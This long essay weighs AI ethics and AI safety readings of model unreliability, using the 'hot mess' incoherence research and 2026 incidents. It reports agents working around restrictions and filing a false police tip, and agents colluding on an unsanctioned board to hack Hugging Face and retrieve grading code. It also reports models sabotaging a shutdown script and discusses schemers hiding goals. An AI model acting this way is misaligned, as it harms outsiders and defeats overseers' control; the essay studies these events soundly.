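Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the link between long reasoning and incoherence. Hägele and colleagues tested this by splitting the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that some questions are harder than others, but the questions could still affect the result in another way. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the four options, while a long one could lead to any of them. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. A model may also reason for longer because it is already unsure, in which case the uncertainty causes the length.

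The paper's results give some support to the idea that long reasoning is a symptom. When the researchers changed the models' settings to allow more reasoning, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself made errors more random, incoherence should have risen. The researchers suggest that allowing more reasoning may give a model more chance to find and correct its mistakes, though they could not see how the companies had implemented the settings.

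Averaging *E* of o4-mini's answers to the same science question also helped, dividing the variance by *E* and leaving the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. For the invented model B, averaging four answers would reduce the variance from 0.04 to 0.01 and the incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. This works for exam questions but not for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, because an agent can't make several attempts and average them.

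Someone who gives a model a long task can expect more of its error to vary between attempts, even without knowing whether the task's length or its difficulty is responsible.

### A misleading name

The LessWrong critique argues that the paper's technical term "incoherence" invites readers to draw conclusions from the word's everyday meaning, which is being confused or self-contradictory. A broken model that always gave the same answer would have an incoherence of zero, while one that hardly ever made a mistake could score 0.999. The critique also accuses the paper of emphasizing the few results in which larger models were more incoherent. In four of the five difficulty groups for Gemma 3, for example, larger models were less incoherent.

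One of the researchers partly agreed in the comments, saying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that parts of the text had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper calls the measure "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. The researchers kept their main finding about long reasoning, which the critique had not disputed.

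In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) identify a deeper problem with comparing models of different sizes. They ran the paper's published code on made-up answers to a three-option question. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.0, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. The simpler squared version gives about 0.89 and 0.11, so the paper's logarithmic formula for multiple-choice questions isn't the cause.

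For multiple-choice tests, they show that the score is roughly

incoherence ≈ (answers that differ from the model's usual answer) / (answers that miss the correct one)

This ratio can rise even when a model becomes steadier. Suppose two models answer ten questions ten times each. The smaller one always gives the same wrong answer to four questions and gets the other six right eight times out of ten. It is wrong 52 times and departs from its usual answer 12 times, so its incoherence is about 23%. The larger one always gives the same wrong answer to one question and gets the other nine right nine times out of ten. It is wrong 19 times and departs from its usual answer 9 times, so its incoherence is about 47%.

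Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the three open-weight families, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. So the larger models were more consistent in the ordinary sense, even in the two families whose incoherence rose. This refutes the impression that larger models behave more erratically, but not the paper's definition of incoherence, which is explicitly about the make-up of the remaining error.

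The same arithmetic can't easily explain the result on reasoning length. Models were less accurate on questions that took longer, and if they had got more of those questions wrong in the same way every time, their incoherence would have fallen.

### Rare misbehaviour looks random

A more serious difficulty for the safety debate appears when the formula is applied to the July exercise. Give each run a 1 if the model's actions affected outsiders and a 0 if they didn't, with 0 as the right result. The average is 9/43, or about 0.21. The squared bias is then 0.04 and the variance 0.17, which gives an incoherence of 0.79. For any yes-or-no misbehaviour that happens in a share *p* of runs,

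incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) / *p* = 1 − *p*

By this measure, rare misbehaviour counts as almost entirely random, whatever its cause. A model that deliberately sabotaged its developer in one run out of a hundred would score 0.99.

Mythos 5's behaviour in those nine runs was not random. Anthropic found that the models in its cybersecurity incidents never stopped trying to solve the exercises. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when the company edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model therefore varied in whether it harmed outsiders, but its goal stayed the same. Measuring whether it worked on the assigned exercise would have shown no variation.

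*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes the related criticism that the single score mixes failures with different causes and remedies. A developer who wants to know why a model misbehaved has to read what it did in each run, because the share of runs that went wrong can't show whether the model made a mistake or followed a plan.

The LessWrong critique adds that the paper assumes there are no deceptive schemers, systems that hide a wrong goal until they can act on it. The framework would count a schemer's consistent pursuit of an unwanted result as bias. But a schemer would answer science questions honestly and behave well in tests it recognized, so the researchers would have no error to split into bias and variance.

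### Tests on newer models

A model can also give different answers without being confused, because the question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference. In one experiment that Graham and colleagues describe, models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers later found that the behaviour largely disappeared when the instructions clearly prioritised allowing the shutdown.

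To exclude such cases, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that were clear and had either high stakes or an obviously good answer. One asked whether it was fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into groups that no single sincere speaker could hold together. If *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*, the spread is

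*H* = −Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*

and *e* raised to the power *H* gives the effective number of positions the model takes. A model that always agrees with itself takes 1 position, and one that splits evenly between two contradictory answers takes 2. If one answer in 20 contradicts the rest, the result is about 1.2.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, took an average of about 1.06 positions. Depending on the model, the 20 answers contained no contradictions for 71% to 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues designed the test to detect only glaring contradictions, so they don't claim that these models are coherent in general. Hägele and colleagues would also expect the least variation on short questions. A model could give consistent advice about drunk driving and still fail in a different way each time it spent ten hours on a physics project.

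The models that did badly were those that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on narrow data. One was a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, the training method used to produce emergent misalignment. It took about 2.4 positions on average. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time. Its score in school mathematics also fell from 94% to 78%, so part of its inconsistency may be a general loss of ability. But other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves without that loss.

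This weakens one use of those experiments. Safety researchers study such models partly as stand-ins for a future AI that steadily pursues a bad goal, and a model that claims to want power in one answer and to be a helpful assistant in the next is a poor stand-in. Such a model is still good evidence that narrow training can do broad damage. When Graham and colleagues fine-tuned two models on politically slanted economics, mixing in an equal number of harmless examples restored consistency, but they ran too few trials to be sure of the remedy.

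### Untidy systems can still be powerful

*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes a reply to the 2023 essay from Lauro Langosco, who led the first CoinRun study. He argued that the question should be how much influence a system exerts on its surroundings, not how coherent it is. The notes give the example of the US Congress, which the survey ranked among the least coherent institutions. If Congress could suddenly achieve almost anything it wanted, its internal disagreements would do little to reassure people who stood in its way.

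Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated part of this. He suggested that a system's effective power is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability grows tenfold while the coherent fraction halves, effective power still grows fivefold. He thought incoherence would at least be visible throughout development, and so less likely to surprise people. But he also considered losing control of a collection of "hot messes" a worryingly plausible risk.

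Companies are also working to make their systems steadier on long tasks, since customers will pay for agents that complete them. Incoherence is undefined for GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on the Zero Energy network, because a model that always succeeds has no error and the formula would divide zero by zero. The measure covers only how a system fails, so it doesn't capture the danger from a capable attacker, which comes from attacks that succeed.

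The 2026 paper supports AI ethics researchers' complaint that the people who rely on these systems often can't predict when a difficult task will go wrong. It also gives these researchers a reason to doubt stories in which an AI follows one hidden plan without making mistakes. It doesn't support treating AI catastrophe as hype, since an industrial accident can also kill many people.

For safety researchers, the paper shifts attention towards what training rewards. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They expect the first gap to shrink as models improve, along with the variance. Greater ability does not close the second gap, so they worry that it could come to account for most of the error wherever developers reward the wrong thing.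 Their tests had clear right answers and, in their view, no meaningful gap of this kind, so the results give little indication of how large the second gap is in practice.

Anthropic's account of its own models fits this worry better than it fits the distracted reactor operator or the secret plotter. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but had seen it willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. If training rewards finishing the task at other people's expense, averaging several attempts won't remove the problem, and a second copy of the model may well approve of what the first one did.

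## Whether the two readings contradict each other

The two readings contradict each other on one main point. Some AI ethics scholars hold that AI's everyday failures make a catastrophe implausible, while many AI safety researchers hold that a system can fail at everyday work and still be strong enough in a few areas to cause one. Most of their other claims are compatible, including that unreliable systems harm people now. People also disagree about what to deal with first, which they can do even when they agree on every fact.

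### Facts, forecasts and priorities

Researchers can settle a dispute about what AI does now with tests and records, and a dispute about a forecast by waiting to see what happens. A dispute about priorities also depends on values, such as how much weight to give people who have already suffered harm.

| Kind of claim | Ethics reading | Safety reading | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Unreliable systems harm people now | Some models already have dangerous skills | Yes |
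| Forecast | AI will not do most jobs dependably for a long time | Severe harm could come within years | Yes, if the harm doesn't require dependable work |
| Forecast | Everyday failures show that catastrophe is not credible | A few capability peaks are enough for catastrophe | No |
| Priority | Deal with documented harms first | Prevent the worst harms first | Not when they compete for the same money or time |

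The contradiction in the third row is exact if both sides speak without qualification. Let *x* be any system that people might realistically build, let *F*(*x*) mean that it often fails at ordinary work, and let *D*(*x*) mean that it could cause a catastrophe. The strong ethics claim is that no system that often fails could cause one:

∀*x* (*F*(*x*) → ¬*D*(*x*))

The safety claim is that at least one such system could:

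∃*x* (*F*(*x*) ∧ *D*(*x*))

Each statement is the negation of the other, so a single example could decide between them. The closest example so far is GPT-6.2 Astra, which fell short of Epoch's standard for employees but still took over the Zero Energy network in all twelve runs. This refutes the claim that a system has to be good at ordinary work before it can seriously damage a company with no active defenders. It doesn't settle the question for human extinction, which would take skills that nobody has shown Astra to have.

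Safety researchers' claim came before the failures of recent models, so they did not invent it to explain those failures away. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argued that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being superintelligent or even as generally capable as people.

A weaker version of the ethics claim is still defensible, which is that failures can make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. How much less likely depends on the skills the catastrophe would require. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI systems capable of a takeover will exist within ten years. They also think today's agents would be twice as likely to show poor judgment if such systems were more than ten years away than if they were closer. By Bayes' rule, the poor judgment lowers the odds from 1:4 to 1:8, and the chance from 20% to about 11%. The same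 poor judgment is only weak evidence about attacks on badly defended networks, so the estimated chance of those attacks should hardly change.

Few people accept every claim in one column. Mitchell documents the failures without concluding that catastrophe is impossible. In 2022, Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control extremely premature. That is a forecast about timing, and it could have been right then but wrong a few years later. Bender and Hanna come closest to accepting a whole column.

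People can agree on the facts and still disagree about priorities. Suppose an agency can fund only one of two programmes. One would prevent 10,000 wrongful benefit cuts this year, and the other would remove a 1% chance of an attack that harms ten million people, which amounts to 100,000 expected victims. An official who compares expected victims will choose to prevent the attack. Another, who thinks the state owes most to people its own software has wronged, can choose to prevent the cuts without making any factual mistake. In practice they would probably argue about the 1% as well, because at 0.05% the expected number of victims falls to 5,000 and the first official should also choose to prevent the cuts.

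Marcus thinks such rankings are a distraction (*AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, 2023). Sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but nobody concludes that doctors should stop working on sepsis. This is a good answer to critics who want one of the two fields to stop its work, though it doesn't help an official who can fund only one programme.

### Two incidents, each read both ways

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal. The police called the two-month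 delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

An ethics scholar would probably start with the police who received the tip. They had not agreed to take part in a test of an AI model, and a false lead about a murder can waste detectives' time or lead them to suspect an innocent person. The harm to that person doesn't depend on how capable the model is. A safety researcher would start with the workarounds. A model that treats a restriction as an obstacle can do only limited harm with a web form, but the same behavior would be far more serious in a model that can take over a network.

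These accounts are compatible, and Anthropic addressed both concerns by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. However, the false tip doesn't support either side's boldest claim. It isn't an example of a capability peak, because filling in a web form takes no superhuman skill. Nor was it harmless incompetence, since the model did get a false report through to the police.

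The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, took more skill. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI scored the test, rather than at stealing the answers. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. These agents changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

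Safety researchers worry most about the message board, because many plans for supervising AI rely on some copies of a model to check others. The agents' interest in the scoring also fits the concern that training can reward models for scoring well rather than for doing what the developers want. The agents did not need to be good at ordinary office work to carry out the attack.

An ethics scholar could reply that a company ran a dangerous test without adequate isolation and that an outside organization bore the consequences. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", a phrase that makes its product sound powerful and draws attention away from its own decisions. California took a similar view of who was responsible when it sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered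 the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If weak isolation was the main cause, such incidents should become rare once companies separate their tests from the outside world. If training has taught agents to get past any barrier they can in pursuit of a score, better isolation will work only until the agents become more skilled. The July break-in doesn't show which explanation is right, because the isolation was poor and the agents were persistent. But it counts against dismissing reports of dangerous AI as marketing, since METR's findings don't depend on a chief executive's claims.

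### Positions that combine the readings

Marcus argued in 2023 that unreliability could itself create large-scale danger. He did not believe that language models would lead to AGI, but he still signed an open letter of concern from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology. His immediate worry was "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that have many users and access to other software and to people. He thought intelligence mattered less than power, which often depends on access, since a fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

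The argument about capability peaks requires a system to be very good at something, but Marcus's argument does not. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is a small example of what he had in mind, because it involved an unremarkable skill, a live internet connection and nobody watching. His view also implies that the danger can grow while the models stay the same, because companies connect them to more things.

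In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan worked out where a person from one side would disagree with a person from the other. Cotra was an adviser at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety research. Narayanan is a Princeton computer scientist whose group measures the reliability of AI agents separately from their ability.

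Narayanan described a "capability-reliability gap" between what models can do and what they do dependably. He thought closing it would take a long time, because agents have to learn from mistakes in real organizations, where mistakes are expensive. Cotra suspected that the gap came from one or two missing skills, especially noticing one's own errors and learning from few examples. If models reached human level at those, reliability might improve all at once. Narayanan agreed that the gap does not logically have to close slowly. Brittleness today is therefore evidence for slow progress only if Narayanan is right about how agents learn. In the physics projects of 2026, agents checked their results with methods that relied on the same wrong assumption as the results themselves. This fits Cotra's diagnosis, but the projects show no sign yet of the sudden improvement.

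Cotra also noticed that she and Narayanan were asking different questions. Narayanan was thinking about how long AI would take to change every line of work, which depends on how quickly the most cautious hospitals and law firms adopt it. Cotra was thinking about where the first explosive consequences would appear, particularly from harmful uses that no regulator or cautious customer slows down. AI could take a long time to change every line of work and still have explosive consequences soon in some areas.

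Narayanan said he would change his mind if attackers gained more than defenders as AI improved. He would then accept that there might be a level of ability at which developers should consider slowing development. To test this, he wanted regular contests between automated attackers and automated defenders, like the Cyber Grand Challenge that DARPA, the American defence research agency, concluded in 2016. The Zero Energy results and the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks have since strengthened Cotra's case, but neither comes from the kind of controlled contest Narayanan asked for.

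Cotra doubted that defenders could rely on AI to keep other AI in check, because the systems might coordinate against people. The message board that OpenAI's agents used lends her doubt a little support, though coordinating to learn how a test is scored is very different from coordinating to seize power.

By November 2026, Narayanan was helping to found a research organization on a view that borrows from both sides. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart opinions on two axes, how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. One corner is "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. Many chief executives of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics hold this belief. The opposite corner contains people who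 treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

Kapoor and colleagues place themselves high on both axes. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and expect people and organizations to set the pace of change. In their medical example, an enthusiast says that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the trials but want to know how to make them faster.

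Expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that leading AI agents had written for Kapoor and colleagues' open-ended tests. The researchers also see a growing gap between work a computer can check and work it can't. They take both as evidence about the speed and shape of AI progress, not as proof of hype. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, took a related view. It counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word did not mean that AI would be unimportant.

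Their argument is weakest where nothing slows the user down, since a criminal, unlike a hospital, doesn't wait for approval before using a new model. They partly answer this by calling for "resilience", meaning defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong, and describe it as the most neglected protection against AI's risks.

Some critics reject any combined position. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call it untenable to recognize the technology's harms and still leave room for responsible use. They are writing about everyday use rather than the debate about catastrophe, but anyone who agrees with them will have little interest in rules for deploying AI well.

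### What the two fields study

The research literature shows how separate the two fields' interests are. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,550 papers (3,555 in a later version). Half came from two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. Safety has no equivalent conference, so the other half came from an existing collection, 35 laboratories and various individual researchers. One author then sorted the papers by the risks they discuss, using titles and abstracts.

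They found seven shared concerns, which the fields often approach differently:

| Shared concern | Typical ethics question | Typical safety question |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a system | Can the person affected understand the decision and act on it? | Can researchers monitor and control what the model does? |
| Benchmarks | Do the tests measure fairness? | Do the tests detect misuse or loss of control? |
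| Changed conditions | Does the system stay fair? | Does the system keep performing well? |
| Governance | Who is accountable? | Does the system stay robust throughout its life? |

The other three are poorly specified systems, secrecy about training data, and malicious use. Each field also covers problems that the other rarely covers. Ethics papers deal with software that manages workers, data collection without consent, and decisions that people have no way to challenge. Safety papers deal with AI that improves itself, agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match what they do.

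Brittleness is a minor topic in ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied the label for biased automated decisions 843 times, compared with 40 for hype and overpromising and 28 for inconsistent decisions. The ethics reading of brittleness therefore reflects the views of some prominent scholars more than those of the field as a whole, at least judging by its two main conferences.

The later version of the study also used a language model to classify how each paper engages with the other field, and it classed 95.4% as disengaged. A paper counts as disengaged if it never discusses the other field as a field, which need not indicate hostility. Someone writing about a new method for inspecting neural networks, for example, usually has no reason to discuss the other field. Of the roughly 160 papers that engaged, 59 were attempts to connect the two fields and 32 were openly confrontational,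 26 of them from the ethics side.

Even these papers seldom rejected a concern outright. Of the 1,254 positions they took on particular risks and remedies, 71% were endorsements, 26% were qualified and 1.4% were objections. A language model also classified these positions, and nobody has compared its classifications with a human reader's. The collection also leaves out essays and social media, where the angriest arguments take place.

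The fields' abstracts are becoming more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The similarity score is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The average similarity between the fields has risen, mostly because safety papers have become more like the typical ethics paper. However, some of the recent rise may come from researchers writing with AI tools, which make scientific prose more uniform. Both fields have also started studying language models, which would make their vocabulary more similar even if their conclusions still differed.

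AI safety and AI ethics researchers still mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Their figures imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. If researchers had chosen co-authors regardless of field, about 49 would have joined one of each.

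The separation is real, but it may not be unusual. Specialists in any science tend to work with one another, and the study does not compare these fields with another neighbouring pair. The separation is also incomplete, since 51% of authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

Roytburg and Miller stress that the connections between the fields are fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. A few very prolific authors would hold any such network together, so the divide doesn't explain most of this concentration. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

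### Whether fear of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Many ethics scholars say talk of extinction takes attention and money away from people whom AI is already hurting. If so, the priorities of ethics and safety researchers would compete even when their factual claims don't conflict.

The best test so far concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

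*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in taking the result as support for assuming that such claims of distraction are false. A survey participant can worry about two things without worrying less about either, but a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the question open for funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented harms.

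The evidence about money is thin and mostly from 2023, when warnings of extinction began to get much more attention. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organization, a grant worth about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, months after the warnings, it made a new grant worth about $443,000 a year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that focused largely on AI's present harms. These figures make a collapse in funding implausible, but the money might have grown faster without the warnings, since ChatGPT had made every AI topic more popular.

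Government agendas have varied in how much attention they give to extreme dangers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain days later, three of the four discussions about risk concerned extreme dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. Roytburg and Miller complain that major international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias. Their example, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, does discuss both bias and unreliable systems, and its contributors include Raji, Kapoor and Narayanan.

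Attention to present harms might even help safety campaigners build public pressure. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting pressure. They find that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Policies that serve both sides, and policies that divide them

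Some policies address both present harms and severe risks, though seldom equally well:

| Policy | Against present harms | Against severe risks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Finds products that don't work | Finds dangerous skills | The two need different tests |
| Incident reporting | Tells victims what happened | Gives early warning | Companies may not notice incidents |
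| Liability | Compensates victims | Rewards caution | No company can pay for a catastrophe |
| Halting frontier training | Does nothing about older systems | Buys time | Very high cost if the danger is remote |
| Licensing | Can require proof that a product works | Can block dangerous models | Concentrates control |
| Resilience | Limits damage from errors | Limits damage from attacks | May not keep up with AI |

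Even if both sides support mandatory testing, the resulting law can leave one of them dissatisfied. A law that covered only the largest new models would not have applied to Idaho's benefits formula, which was small and crude. Testing only whether a product does its job would not catch a model that does its job but also leaves its sandbox. A useful law would require both kinds of test, but each only for the systems where it matters. A benefits formula, for example, would not need to be tested for the ability to hack.

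Incident reporting has fewer drawbacks. A duty to report quickly would have helped the Philadelphia police and warned other developers about the workarounds, but Anthropic had to detect the false tip before it could report it. Ethics scholars could do more work on incident reporting. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of 38 bridge-building safety papers addressed public oversight, including audits and incident reports, as did one of 21 bridge-building ethics papers.

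Liability works best when a company can pay for the harm it causes. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most a tenth, and the company has too little reason to prevent the rest. Lawsuits like California's can therefore encourage companies to isolate tests better, but people who fear a catastrophe will also want rules that apply before any harm occurs.

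Reducing one harm can also increase another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier findings that methods for reducing toxic language made models' predictions more biased against marginalized groups. Such a method can make a model safer on average but worse for the people ethics scholars most want to protect, and an average score would hide this.

The two sides would disagree most sharply over a halt to training the most advanced models, though the division isn't exact. Marcus supported the 2023 letter calling for a pause while doubting that AGI was near. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors criticized the letter for its focus on hypothetical dangers. For someone who thinks that failures disprove the danger, a halt would sacrifice a lot for little gain, and it would leave every faulty benefits formula and face recognition system in use.

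Narayanan considers a pause one of the least effective ways to reduce the risk of a biological attack, but he does not rule it out. Cotra asked him to imagine a trial showing that AI could talk random high school students through making smallpox. He said he could then see a case for "some version of a pause", provided the evidence was compelling and attackers couldn't switch to a freely available model. His opposition depends on facts that researchers could investigate, so better evidence could narrow the disagreement.

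Licensing raises a question about power that evidence alone won't settle. If developers need permission to train or release a powerful model, large companies can afford the lawyers and tests, but universities and small firms may not be able to. Ethics scholars who worry about concentrated power have reason to object even if they accept that such models are dangerous. Safety researchers answer that nobody can recall a dangerous model once anyone can download it. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study, openness was the only one of 15 themes that the three groups of engaged papers raised at significantly different rates.

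Resilience has the broadest appeal, but there is a dispute over whether it can replace restrictions. Narayanan argues that society should assume every model can escape and copy itself. In his view, people can build defences gradually if weak models spread first, whereas a world that relies on containment will be unprepared when containment fails. He also argues that governments lose legitimacy when they limit freedom because of speculative dangers, citing the backlash against SB 1047, a fairly modest Californian safety bill.

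Cotra replied that a gradual defence works only if the danger also grows gradually. If AI companies use their best systems mainly to speed up their own research, outsiders may meet a very capable model with little practice on weaker ones. The two nevertheless agreed that outsiders should be able to see how AI companies use their own systems internally, which would show which of them was right. Narayanan said his views would change substantially if companies were handing over broad decisions and large sums of money to AI. They also agreed that the world is badly prepared for pandemics. Stricter checks on who orders DNA would help against an attacker with or without AI, and they can be adopted without first deciding how capable the models are.
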